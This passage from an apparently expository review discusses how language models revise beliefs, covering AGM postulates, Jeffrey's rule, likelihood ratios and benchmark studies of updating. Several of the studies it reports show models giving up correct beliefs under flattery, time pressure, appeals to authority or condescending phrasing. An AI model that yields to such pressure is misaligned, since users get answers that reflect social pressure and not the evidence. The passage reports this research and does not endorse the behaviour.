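- "−1, 7, 8" fits the hidden rule. This eliminates the difference rule and leaves only "ascending".
- A correction states that "−1, 7, 8" actually breaks the rule. "Ascending" must now go, and the difference rule must come back.

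The other puzzle concerns faults in an electrical circuit. In both puzzles, Xu and colleagues counted an item as failed if the model gave a wrong list in any of three runs. With Qwen3.5-9B, 47.0% of the rule items failed when the list should have stayed the same, and 60.0% failed after a correction. The three-run criterion is strict, since a failure rate of about 19% per run would produce the 47.0% if runs fail independently. The 47.0% also includes errors in which the model misread the evidence early on and then kept the same wrong list.

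Even so, redundant evidence tests AGM better than anything in Belief-R. The evidence is compatible with the old beliefs, so inclusion and vacuity both apply. If "4, 5, 6" rules out neither remaining rule, the list of possible rules must not change. Dropping a rule violates inclusion, because the model has drawn a conclusion that doesn't follow, and bringing back an eliminated rule violates vacuity, because the model has given up a belief without need.

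Corrections are different because they contradict what the model believed. AGM requires the model to accept the corrected label and drop "ascending", but it doesn't require the model to remember the earlier messages that now imply the difference rule. The benchmark gets its answer by recalculating everything from a corrected list of evidence, as it does for withdrawn premises.

Xu and colleagues also added messages that were not evidence, such as flattery, time pressure and appeals to authority. Qwen3.5-9B then failed 83.7% of the rule items and 95.4% of the circuit items that it had solved without these messages. Appeals to authority had the largest effect. Three larger models, including GPT-5.2, had error rates between 20.0% and 46.7% in a pilot on 135 rule items with such messages. If an authority's statement of a wrong answer counts as an input, the success postulate requires the model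 to believe that answer. A model that rightly ignores the statement is following credibility-limited revision. It is harder to tell which messages to ignore outside a puzzle, and Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained to filter out too much could ignore legitimate corrections.

A prompt that explained how to track the evidence didn't reliably help, and it raised Qwen3.5-9B's failures after corrections in the rule puzzle from 60.0% to 69.0%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for overlap between its list and the correct one, reduced these failures to 8.0%. Much of this improvement transferred, unlike the gains from the priority task. After training only on the rule puzzle, the model's failures on circuit corrections fell from 62.7% to 21.4%, and its failures on noisy rule items fell to 18.6%, although it had seen no noise in training. However, the two puzzles share a format,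 which probably makes transfer easier.

A model's beliefs in these puzzles also depend on how one asks about them. When Xu and colleagues had the untrained model rank the hypotheses, it sometimes gave first place to a supported hypothesis that it had left off its list. In those cases, an experimenter who scored only the lists would conclude that the model had given up a hypothesis it still ranked above all the others.

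### Tests that name the postulates

*AGM-Bench*, which covers seven models and 2,400 synthetic scenarios, is the most direct test of AGM in language models. All seven models usually accepted the new information and stayed consistent, but they often failed on inclusion and on "preservation", the benchmark's term for keeping unrelated beliefs stable. The pattern was similar on the priority task, where models accepted the message but lost a belief they should have kept.

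Some of the results on keeping beliefs do not show violations of AGM. *AGM-Bench* equates inclusion with minimal change, which is a stronger requirement. A model can violate inclusion itself only when the input is compatible with its old beliefs. Preservation in the benchmark's sense is not one of the eight postulates either, since amnesic revision satisfies all eight without it. It is still reasonable to want preservation from a model, and for most users it matters more than several of the postulates.

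Over several revisions in a row, the models kept retracted information and gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Models trained to reason at length, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 (both since replaced by newer models), were better at a single revision but deteriorated faster than ordinary chat models as revisions accumulated. Giving up unaffected beliefs resembles the case of the red animal that turns out not to be a bird, where the Darwiche–Pearl postulates permit the error and the independence postulate forbids it.

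### Which belief should go?

Park, Lim and Choi tell the model which premise to withdraw, and Xu and colleagues tell it which observation to correct. Contradictions in ordinary text rarely come with such directions. If a model believes that all ferries to the island leave from pier 2 and that a certain boat is a ferry to the island, then a report of that boat leaving from pier 5 could lead it to give up either belief. When psychologists gave people similar choices between a conditional and a plain fact, people gave up the conditional more readily, especially when the problem came with an everyday story instead of symbols. AGM permits either choice, so a model that differed from people would not be irrational by AGM's standard.

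A contradiction alone can leave even more doubt about which beliefs to adopt. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber et al., 2024) discusses this problem for edits to a model's weights, but a sentence in a prompt raises it too. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else. If it learns that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there are several possible new addresses and little reason to prefer one. An experimenter who marks one of these answers as correct is testing whether the model shares a particular plausibility ranking, which the AGM postulates leave to the reasoner.

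More surprising inputs make the problem worse. If the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo astronauts might have brought back cheese and reported it as rock, or something stranger might have happened. Hase and colleagues would like models to accept even this claim if it came from a universally trusted source, but they note that nobody can list its consequences well enough to grade a model's revised beliefs. They also note that model-editing datasets usually supply a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in London" without a source or supporting evidence. A model that doesn't accept this sentence may be updating too little, or it may be discounting an unsourced claim as most people would.

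They addressed this by building a small test setting in which the correct answers can be calculated. They generated noisy sentences from facts in the Wikidata database, trained a language model on them from scratch, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. For each edit, the Bayesian model gave the exact probability that every related claim should then have. The edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from these, and edits generalised poorly to related facts. These edits changed the model's weights, and in-context updating might do better or worse. The method can measure a model's error even when the model divides its confidence among several possible revised worlds, so nobody has to choose a single one as correct.

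## What does Jeffrey conditioning demand?

An AGM reasoner can accept a middling report about the ferry, refuse it or suspend judgement, but it cannot move from 0.1 to 0.5. Probability theory allows that move, but its standard rule, conditioning, assumes that the evidence makes some claim certain. A reasoner who conditions on a claim E sets the new probability of every claim X to its old probability given E, so P'(X) = P(X|E). The probability of E becomes 1, and no further conditioning can lower it. A model that conditioned on H after reading one web page about the ferry would therefore remain certain of pier 5, whatever evidence it later conditioned on.

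The model could instead condition on the safer claim that the page names pier 5. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, agree that a reasoner should do this if it can. But it requires prior probabilities for the report, both if H is true and if H is false, and a reasoner may never have considered how much weight the source deserves. The calculation can also be very demanding. The probabilities a language model gives to text are different from the ones needed here. They are for the page's text following the words "the ferry leaves from pier 5", not for someone publishing the page if the ferry did leave from there.

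In 1965, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for experiences that change the probability of a claim without making anything certain, such as a glance at a jellybean in dim light. Given the claim's new probability, the rule specifies how the probabilities of all other claims should change.

### The rule and the ferry

Write P for the probabilities before the change and P' for those after it. Jeffrey's rule is:

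P'(K) = P(K|H) P'(H) + P(K|not-H) P'(not-H)

In the ferry example, K (the ticket office is at pier 5) has a probability of 0.8 given H and 0.05 given not-H. If a report moves H from 0.1 to 0.5, K must move from 0.125 to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.425. The four possible worlds change as follows:

| Ferry | Ticket office | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pier 5 | Pier 5 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Pier 5 | Elsewhere | 0.02 | 0.10 |
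| Pier 2 | Pier 5 | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| Pier 2 | Elsewhere | 0.855 | 0.475 |

The two pier 5 worlds keep their ratio of 4 to 1, and the two pier 2 worlds keep theirs of 1 to 19. This is rigidity, the assumption that P'(K|H) = P(K|H) and P'(K|not-H) = P(K|not-H). By the law of total probability, any coherent new probabilities satisfy P'(K) = P'(K|H) P'(H) + P'(K|not-H) P'(not-H). Rigidity lets us substitute the old conditional probabilities for the new ones, which gives the rule.

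A model that moves the probability of H to 0.5 but leaves K at 0.125 has therefore either changed its view of how ticket offices depend on ferries or become incoherent. Moving K to 0.8 would be too much, because that value is right only if the model is certain of H.

When the report bears on K only through H, rigidity is reasonable. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that Jeffrey's rule then gives the same result as conditioning on the report itself, provided that the new probability of H also comes from conditioning on the report. A plain statement that the ferry has moved probably bears on K only through H, but a photograph of a sailing notice on the door of a ticket office at pier 5 does not, because it is direct evidence about the office.

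### A new probability or a likelihood ratio?

"I'm 90% sure it's pier 5" can mean two things. Goldszmidt and Pearl (2013), in *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable*, distinguish a report that fixes what to believe "all things considered" from one that gives the strength of a single piece of evidence, "nothing else considered". Jeffrey's rule applies to the first kind of report. For the second, Judea Pearl proposed virtual evidence, which treats the report as an unnamed observation with a stated likelihood ratio and multiplies the prior odds by that ratio.

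A source that is right 90% of the time, whichever pier is in use, has a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1. Its report raises H from 0.1 to 0.5 and K to 0.425. Setting H to 0.9 on the strength of the same report would ignore the prior and raise K to 0.725. Out of 1,000 such ferries, 100 have moved to pier 5, and the source correctly reports 90 of them as moved. It also wrongly reports 90 of the other 900 as moved, so only half of its "pier 5" reports are true.

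Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, gives a medical example. One person in a hundred has a disease, and a test comes out positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Someone reads a result in the dark and is 80% sure that it is positive. If the 80% is the new probability of a positive result, the probability of disease is 12%. If it is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 in favor of a positive result, the probability of disease is 3%, because a positive result was only 6% probable to begin with and the evidence raises that to about 20%. Both calculations then use Jeffrey's rule to get from the test result to the disease.

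Setting H to 0.9 would be right if the speaker had already accounted for everything the model knows. Goldszmidt and Pearl illustrate this with a party. Bill will probably stay at home if Mary goes, and Mary's smart clothes suggest that she is going. Then someone reports a strong hunch that Bill will come. If the informant knows nothing about Mary, the two clues cancel out and we should be unsure about both guests. If the informant already knows about Mary's clothes and her effect on Bill, we should expect Bill to come and Mary to stay at home. Goldszmidt and Pearl find the first reading more natural. It also seems the better default for a model, since few people who write web pages know what the model has already read.

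The two kinds of input also behave differently when repeated. A second instruction to set the probability of H to 0.5 changes nothing, but a second independent report with a ratio of 9 raises it from 0.5 to 0.9. Setting a probability therefore avoids counting copies of the same message twice, but it can't combine the evidence from independent messages.

Specialists do not agree on how to combine several results. Jacobs (2024), in *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, sent about a hundred colleagues in AI and medical statistics a problem about a disease that 5% of people have, with two positive tests and one negative. Multiplying the evidence, as Pearl would, lowers the probability of disease to about 4%. Averaging the separate updates, which Jacobs associates with Jeffrey, raises it to about 7%. Multiplying is suitable when all three tests are on one person, and averaging when they are on three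 different people. Of the seventeen colleagues who replied, several used Pearl's update and none used Jeffrey's.

### Where does the new probability come from?

Jeffrey's rule applies only once H has its new probability, and it doesn't limit what that probability can be. A model that read the joke about glue on pizza, moved its probability for H to 0.99 and adjusted its other beliefs to match would satisfy the rule. Voorbraak (2013), in *Probabilistic Belief Change*, shows that even the two-way version of the rule allows many belief states to change into any other. Weisberg (2009), in *Commutativity or Holism?*, concludes that the rule is empty without an account of its inputs, because someone can always choose inputs that produce the result they want.

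Jeffrey answered that the inputs come from involuntary psychological processes, which are neither rational nor irrational. Weisberg disagrees, since someone who smells strawberries and becomes more confident in Marxism is surely making a mistake. Jeffrey's answer is even less convincing for an AI model, because its developers want to know whether reading a page should move it to a probability of 0.5 or 0.99, and they can train it to respond differently.

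Using a likelihood ratio is a better response to the objection. In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field proposed that each experience multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by a fixed factor. Weisberg calls this a bare sketch, because Field did not say which experiences get which factors. For reports, the factor can be based on the reliability of the source.

In 1980, Daniel Garber found a problem with Field's proposal. If each glance at the jellybean multiplies the odds by the same factor, anyone who keeps glancing at it will become almost certain of its colour without learning anything new. A model that counted every copy of a web page at full strength would make the same mistake. The natural reply is that the observer learns almost nothing from a second identical glance, so its factor should be close to 1. But the factor then depends on what the observer has already seen, so it is no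 longer the fixed number Field proposed.

### Does the order of the messages matter?

If one message sets H to 0.5 and another sets it to 0.8, the model ends up with whichever value it read last. Order can also matter when the messages concern different claims. In the ferry example, setting H to 0.5 and then K to 0.6 leaves H at 0.63. Setting K to 0.6 and then H to 0.5 leaves H at 0.5 and K at 0.67. This looks like a flaw, since the model received the same two instructions in both cases.

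Marc Lange replied in 2000 that reversing the order of the numbers does not reverse the order of the evidence. Weisberg explains this with two glances at a jellybean. Suppose the first glance raises the probability that it is red from 0.1 to 0.8, and the second raises it to 0.9. The first multiplies the odds by 36 and the second by 2.25. To go from 0.1 to 0.9 and then down to 0.8, the first glance would have to multiply the odds by 81, and the second would have to count against red. The result differs because the glances are different.

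With fixed ratios, the order of the updates doesn't matter. A ratio of 9 for H and a ratio of 3 for K leave H at 0.70 and K at 0.69 in either order, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. Field proved that this holds in general. Carl Wagner proved in 2002 that, under mild conditions, two Jeffrey updates give the same result in either order only if each multiplies the odds by the same factor whether it comes first or second.

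Pettigrew and Weisberg consider a reader who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning and then sees an equally well-informed columnist give 80%. Splitting the difference gives 60%, but if the reader does this with several columnists and uses Jeffrey's rule to update their other beliefs after each change, their final opinion can depend on the order of the columns. Multiplying the reader's odds by the columnist's gives about 73%, and the order then makes no difference. They prove that this is the only method that always removes the effect of order while treating the two opinions symmetrically and meeting three other mild conditions. The symmetry condition limits how well the result applies to an AI model, because a model and its source are rarely equally well informed.

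The order of evidence should sometimes matter. A traffic light that turns from red to green supports a different conclusion from one that turns from green to red. The dates on two notices can carry the same kind of information, so a model should treat them as part of the evidence.

### What if the source turns out to be joking?

Weisberg's own objection is more serious for a model that reads the web. Let J be the claim that the page's author is joking, with a prior of 0.2. Before the model reads the page, J has no bearing on where the ferry goes, so P(H|J) = P(H) = 0.1. Reading the page then raises the probability of H to 0.5. If the model later learns that the author was joking, that probability should fall back to 0.1.

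Under Jeffrey's rule, learning J can't change the probability of H. J and H are independent at the start, so J has a probability of 0.2 whether H is true or false. Rigidity keeps both of those conditional probabilities at 0.2 after the update, so J and H remain independent and learning J leaves H at 0.5. With fixed ratios, the problem also arises in the reverse order. If the page must always multiply the odds of H by 9, even a model that already knew about the joke would have to move H to 0.5.

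Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applies the rule to the wrong set of alternatives. Rigidity fails for H and not-H here, so the reasoner should use a finer division. Suppose a sincere author names pier 5 with probability 0.9 if the ferry leaves from there and never otherwise, while a joker names it with probability 0.45 regardless. The page is still 9 times as likely if H is true as if H is false, so it moves H to 0.5. But conditioning on the page also changes the probability of a joke (J) from 0.2 to 0.11 if H is true and to 1 if H is false. The model can account for this by assigning new probabilities to all four combinations of H and J. If it then learns that the author was joking, H correctly falls to 0.1.

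Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also argues that the paradox does not arise, because a reasoner with even a slight hunch about what caused its beliefs to change must include that cause in the alternatives. Gallow instead accepts Weisberg's argument and proposes a new rule for evidence whose meaning depends on background theory. Weisberg later extended the objection to ranking theory, which orders worlds by degrees of implausibility much as AGM revision does, so giving up probabilities may not avoid it.

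Wagner's reply has a drawback that Weisberg anticipated. The finer the alternatives, the more the update depends on the new probabilities someone assigns to them, and the less Jeffrey's rule contributes. For a model reading a prompt, this drawback seems acceptable. Weisberg's argument is hardest to answer for raw perception, where a person may have no words for what caused a belief. A prompt contains the report in words, often with its source, so the model can easily include the possibility of a joke among the alternatives.

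### When does the rule match full conditioning?

Grünwald and Halpern compare updating on the content of a message with updating on the fact that the message arrived in *Updating Probabilities*. The two methods give different answers in the Monty Hall puzzle, where a contestant picks one of three doors and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. If the contestant considers only that the car is not behind the opened door, the two remaining doors seem equally likely to hide it. But a contestant who also considers how the host chooses which door to open will see that switching wins two times in three.

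They prove exactly when Jeffrey's rule matches full conditioning. Assume that the input is accurate, so that H really has the stated probability among cases with this message. The rule then matches full conditioning if and only if the message is equally probable in every world where H is true, and equally probable in every world where H is false, though the two probabilities can differ.

Suppose that when the ferry moves to pier 5, the harbour staff always post a notice if the ticket office moves too, but only a quarter of the time if it doesn't. The notice then raises the probability that the office has moved (K), given that the ferry has (H), from 0.8 to 0.94. If the notice puts H at 0.5, K should be about 0.50, instead of the 0.425 that Jeffrey's rule gives by keeping the probability of K given H at 0.8.

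Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition can hold if every possible message concerns the same alternatives, such as pier 2 and pier 5, and carries no information beyond their probabilities. They think few realistic cases meet the condition and that ignoring how messages arise is likely to mislead. The error in the ferry example is modest, but an experimenter should choose a K that the source had no reason to consider when deciding whether to write.

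### Testing whether other beliefs follow

Jeffrey's rule allows a test that needs no judgement about how reliable the source is:

1. Without the document in the prompt, ask separate copies of the model how probable K is, supposing H and supposing not-H.
2. With the document in the prompt, ask other copies how probable H is and how probable K is.
3. Put the first two answers and the new probability of H into Jeffrey's rule, and compare the result with the new probability of K.

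If the report moves the model's probability for H to 0.95, its probability for K should be about 0.76. A model that gave K this probability would pass the test, even if the report justified only 0.5 for H. The test measures only whether the change in H carries over correctly to K, so it needs to be paired with a separate test of how far H should move.

A failure can have two causes. To tell them apart, the experimenter keeps the document in the prompt and asks again how probable K is, supposing H and supposing not-H. If these answers fit the model's new probabilities for H and K, the model is coherent but its conditional probabilities have changed, possibly for a good reason such as the photograph of the ticket office door. If they don't fit, the model is incoherent.

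The wording of the question also matters. "How probable is it that, if the ferry leaves from pier 5, the office is there?" could be mistaken for a question about the logician's conditional, which is false only when the ferry is at pier 5 and the office isn't. In the ferry example, that conditional has a probability of 0.98, while the test requires the conditional probability, which is 0.8. An experimenter can also calculate the conditional probability by estimating the probability of H and K together and dividing it by the probability of H. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a conditional statement as its main method and this kind of calculation as a check.

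Nobody seems to have published this test for prompted language models. Hase and colleagues compared related probabilities with exact Bayesian answers, but they did so after editing a model's weights, not after prompting it. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) examines whether the change in a claim's own probability fits the evidence, which is a different question. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) checks whether probabilities for related events fit together, both in separate chats and within one chat. It treats agreement within one chat as the weaker requirement, which is a reason to use separate copies here.

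The closest experiment is in *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), which tested whether seven frontier models obey the law of total probability at a single time. In one set of items, a model saw reports on a claim and the track records of their sources. In separate calls, Potash asked for the probability of the claim, the probability that a source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careful or careless. He then compared the model's stated probability for the claim with the one implied by its other answers. The average gap was 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than 2 percentage points, but 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Gaps were close to zero when a synthetic item stated every number, and much larger in some items where the model had to turn verbal descriptions into probabilities.

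Good scores here do not guarantee good scores on the propagation test, because a model can be coherent before and after reading a document and still change its conditional probabilities for no reason. Potash's results do help in designing that test, because they show that rewording the questions made the gap vary by between 0.16 and 0.64 in log-odds, depending on the model. A model that left K at 0.125 when it should be at 0.425 would be off by 1.6, which is easy to detect. If K should move only from 0.40 to 0.45, the difference is 0.2, and the experimenter would need to average over many wordings to detect it.

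## Do models' probabilities move as far as the evidence warrants?

The propagation test doesn't show how far H itself should move. Researchers can assess this by comparing a model's update with the likelihoods the model itself assigns, or by building an artificial task in which the right answer can be calculated. Studies that do neither can show that an update depends on something it shouldn't, but not whether it is too small or too large.

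### Comparing updates with a model's own likelihoods

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* takes the first approach. In the ferry example, an experimenter using its method would record the probabilities a model gives to "pier 5" and "pier 2" as the next words, before and after it reads a notice. The change in the log-odds is the observed update. The experimenter would then tell one copy of the model that the ferry leaves from pier 5 and another that it leaves from pier 2, and record the probability each copy gives to the text of the notice. The log of the ratio of these two probabilities is the update that Bayes's rule requires.

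The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the required and the observed updates, measured here over 6,460 combinations of rival claims, evidence and conversation history. It was 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 and 0.74 for a version of Qwen2.5 with 14.8 billion parameters. Across all the models, the coefficient tended to rise with model size, and its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.906. This trend may not extend to today's chat models, because the models tested had only been pretrained and none was much larger than that version of Qwen2.5.

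A correlation can't show whether updates are large enough. A model that always moved half as far as Bayes's rule requires would still have a correlation of 1. The slope of the observed updates against the required ones is more informative, and it should be 1. For the ten models with published slopes, it was between 0.30 and 0.48. At a slope of 0.48, a notice with a likelihood ratio of 9 would move H from 0.1 to about 0.24, when it should reach 0.5. Between 24% and 36% of the updates went in the wrong direction.

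These slopes suggest that the models' probabilities move too little, but they may exaggerate the shortfall. The wording of a notice can make its text more or less probable for reasons unrelated to piers. This adds noise to the required updates, which flattens the fitted line. The slope was indeed lower when the evidence text was less probable.

### Irrelevant and conflicting passages

Irrelevant evidence should leave a model's confidence unchanged. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. Each model answered questions with and without a passage and stated its confidence in each answer. The table gives the results for science questions, in percent.

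| Passage | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 67 | 93 | 73 |
| Supporting | 94 | 84 | 99 | 92 |
| Supporting, plus contradictions of half of it | 95 | 85 | 98 | 91 |
| Conflicting | 83 | 57 | 88 | 68 |
| Irrelevant | 71 | 53 | 86 | 70 |

Supporting passages raised confidence, as they should. Irrelevant passages lowered it more than conflicting ones did, which is more than the evidence warranted. GPT-3.5's accuracy also fell with irrelevant passages, so some loss of confidence was appropriate, but the original error was letting the passage affect the answer. Irrelevant passages from a completely different field did less harm than those about other science questions.

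The small drop after conflicting passages is harder to interpret, because the confidence refers to whatever answer the model then gives. If a model switches from a right answer at 85% confidence to the passage's wrong answer at 83%, the measured confidence hardly moves even though the model has made a large update. Measuring that update would require asking for the model's confidence in the same claim before and after it reads the passage. The fault is clearer on the arithmetic questions, where conflicting explanations raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

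Some of these results also depend on how one measures confidence. When Kim and colleagues estimated confidence by sampling several answers, irrelevant passages no longer reliably lowered it. Stronger evidence, such as a controlled experiment instead of a witness's observation, raised the models' stated confidence but not the probabilities of their answer tokens.

### When the right explanation is a new kind of rule

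Suppose a ferry that should leave from pier 2 leaves from pier 5 on three Saturdays. Three separate mix-ups could explain this, but so could a weekend timetable, and only the timetable predicts where the ferry will be next Saturday. A reasoner who never considers a weekend timetable can't give it any probability, however strong the evidence becomes.

*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle with this structure. Each number from 1 to 16 has a label of 0 or 1, and each label a model sees has an 8% chance of being wrong. The simple rules are thresholds, such as "1 from 4 upwards", and the richer rules are intervals, such as "1 from 4 to 12". If the labels fit a threshold at 4 except for 0s at 13, 14 and 16, the interval from 4 to 12 explains all three exceptions. It also predicts a 0 at 15, where the threshold predicts a 1.

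To measure how strongly a model responds to such a pattern, Li and colleagues compared two histories that every threshold rule fits equally well. An interval explains the anomalies in one history but not in the other. At a number where the two kinds of rule disagree, they calculated:

κ = the model's difference in log-odds between the histories ÷ a Bayesian predictor's difference

The Bayesian predictor's prior matches how often the puzzle uses each kind of rule. A model with a κ of 0.25 makes a quarter of the shift it should. With three anomalies, κ was between 0.09 and 0.43 for 14 models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, taken from successive training stages of three model families.

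A low prior for intervals does not explain the models' small updates. It only subtracts a constant from the log-odds. Lowering the prior from 0.25 to 0.005 subtracts about 4.2, and the evidence from three anomalies largely makes up for it. After three anomalies, every Bayesian predictor with a prior of at least 0.005 had a κ above 0.80. An even lower prior could produce a κ of 0.09 or 0.43 at that point, but κ would then have to rise in a particular way as more anomalies appeared. Li and colleagues plotted κ for all 126 combinations of model, context and prompt format, and none of the curves matched the one expected from any prior. The test can detect a low prior. When they trained a small model further on data without intervals, its κ stayed within 0.03 of the curve for its new, tiny prior.

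The language models also changed their predictions in the wrong place, moving too little where the new rule applied and too much where it made no difference. An interval that ends at 12 should change the predictions above 12 but not those well below it. The models showed no detectable jump at the end of the interval, yet they shifted their predictions well below it by 0.5 to 2.6 in log-odds. A shift of 2.6 takes a probability from 0.9 to 0.4. The models responded roughly as if they had explained the anomalies by moving the threshold.

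The models' decisions responded even less than their predictions. Models could pay to use a predictor that included intervals. At the points where paying was the best choice, their predictions had moved toward the interval rule 53% to 65% of the time, but ten of the thirteen models tested never paid. Someone who looked only at the decisions would have concluded that the anomalies had no effect.

### How much evidence is an answer worth?

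An observer who starts with no view about a coin's bias gives heads a probability of 0.5 after one head in two tosses, and also after twenty heads in forty. One more head should move the first estimate to 0.6 but the second only to 0.51. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a second study led by the same first author, distinguishes a belief's content, which is the current estimate, from its weight, which is how many new observations that estimate counts for.

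Weight matters more for beliefs about rates, such as how often a source is right, than for a single claim such as H, where Bayes's rule needs only the prior and the likelihood ratio. For example, a source with 90 correct reports out of 100 should lose less credibility after its next mistake than one with 9 out of 10.

To measure weight, Li and colleagues gave models a set of old tosses with varying shares of heads, added m new tosses, and fitted the final estimate p to both:

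p = c + a × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads)

w = m(a/S)

Here a measures how much the estimate still depends on the old tosses, S measures how much it depends on the new ones, and c is a constant. An ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones has a = 64/82 and S = 16/82. The total is 82 because the starting assumption counts as two extra tosses. The weight w is then 16 × 64/16 = 64, which correctly matches the number of old tosses. Dividing a by S also cancels the effect of a model squeezing all its estimates toward the middle.

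The old tosses came either as a list of outcomes or as a summary of how many were heads and tails. Both forms contain the same evidence about the coin, so 64 tosses should have a weight of 64 in either. Nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, answering without written reasoning, gave the list a weight of 20 to 53 and the summary a weight of 9 to 151. The table shows results for five of these models on two questions, which asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses and the probability of heads on the next toss.

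| Model | List, next 100 | Summary, next 100 | List, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

A model with a weight below 64 gives new evidence too much influence relative to old evidence, and one with a weight above 64 gives it too little. Suppose a model's estimate is 0.5 after 64 tosses and it then sees 12 heads in 16. The correct weight of 64 would raise the estimate to about 0.55, a weight of 20 to 0.61, and a weight of 151 to only 0.52. After reading a list, all the models with a readable weight overweighted new evidence. After reading a summary, some overweighted it and others underweighted it, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Together with the shallow slopes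 of the pretrained models, this suggests that language models have no general tendency to update too little or too much.

Even the position of the new tosses on the page mattered. When Llama-3.1-8B predicted the next outcome from 64 old tosses followed by 16 new ones, the slope S for the new tosses was 0.36 if they began on a new line and zero if they continued the old line. The correct value was 0.20 in both cases.

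Li and colleagues suggest that the models compute an estimate from whatever earlier text they attend to, rather than keeping a running count of the evidence. When they hid the first 48 of 64 outcomes from the later positions in Llama-3.1-8B, the list's weight fell to 29% of its original value, even though the model had processed the other 16 outcomes with access to the first 48. They also changed three models' estimates by altering internal activations, so that no text in the prompt supported the change. In two of the models, 16 tosses removed most of this change, while a neutral passage about a library did not. The third model retained the change about as well as a belief based on real tosses, so the explanation may not fit every model design.

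Written reasoning largely solved the problem. Three models that first wrote out the old and new counts gave both the list and the summary a weight of 58 to 67. When they miscounted, their answers matched the miscount. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight close to 64, though Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list.

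### The wording of the claim and of the question

The way someone states a claim can be evidence. "The capital of France might be London" commits the speaker to less than "The capital of France is definitely London", so it should have less influence. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) phrased 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and tested open models with up to 30 billion parameters on facts they already knew. A model counted as persuaded if it answered yes to the false claim and no to the true one.

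Hedged claims and reports such as "my brother believes" persuaded the models less than average, which is reasonable. Commands to remember the claim, a formal tone and appeals to authority persuaded them more, and so did addressing them as if they were children ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London"). Baby talk gives no reason to believe a claim, so it shouldn't have made the claim more persuasive. Suppositions were also persuasive, but a model that answers "London" after "Suppose London is the capital of France" may just be answering under that supposition.

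Du and colleagues' results cannot show whether the models updated by the right amount. All the claims were false, so a model that ignored every user would look best. The yes-or-no answers also don't reveal partial updates. A model whose credence in the true capital fell from 0.99 to 0.6 might still answer correctly and be counted as not having updated.

In *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), models read a description of a scene and estimated the probability that a statement about it was true. Separate copies also read a sentence that a person had written to make the statement more or less likely. It began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The first wording moved probabilities in the intended direction in all 15 configurations (each a model with particular settings), by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. The hearsay wording moved them 2.0 to 8.9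 points less in 13 of the 15.

Some discount for hearsay makes sense, since an unnamed speaker may be wrong. But the "someone said" wording also made more probabilities move in the opposite direction from the evidence. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share that did so rose from 9.2% to 11.7%. In one item about two college football players, the added sentence claimed that the players were all 10 years old. Gemma 4 26B lowered its probability for the statement from 80% to 0% when it had "learned" this, but raised it to 100% when "someone said" it. Dismissing the claim as absurd would justify leaving the probability at 80%, but not raising it.

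How the models were asked for a probability also mattered. Jhang had them give five estimates with a weight for each, and took the weighted average. This produced fewer answers near 0% or 100% in every configuration, which leaves more room to measure later movement. But it also cut OLMo-2-7B's average movement from 20.0 points to 6.3, while hardly changing Claude Sonnet 5.5's. Jhang does not say which amount is right, because the people who labelled the sentences recorded only which direction each should move the probability.

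Individual answers are too noisy to reveal most of these effects. When Jhang gave the models the same single-estimate prompt twice, the two answers differed by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. Qwen3-8B's estimates moved only 2.0 points less when the evidence was hearsay, and Jhang could detect this only by averaging over 240 scenes.

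## What do Bayesian models of source reliability demand?

How much a model should update on "someone said that" depends on how often such speakers are right, which Jhang's experiment did not specify. Suppose a source answers a two-way question correctly with probability r, whichever answer is true. It says "pier 5" with probability r if H is true and 1 − r if H is false, so its report has a likelihood ratio of r/(1 − r). At 90% accuracy, the ratio is 9. A source that is right two times in three has a ratio of 2, which raises the probability of H from 0.1 to only 0.18. At r = 0.5 the report provides no evidence, and below 0.5 it is evidence for the other pier.

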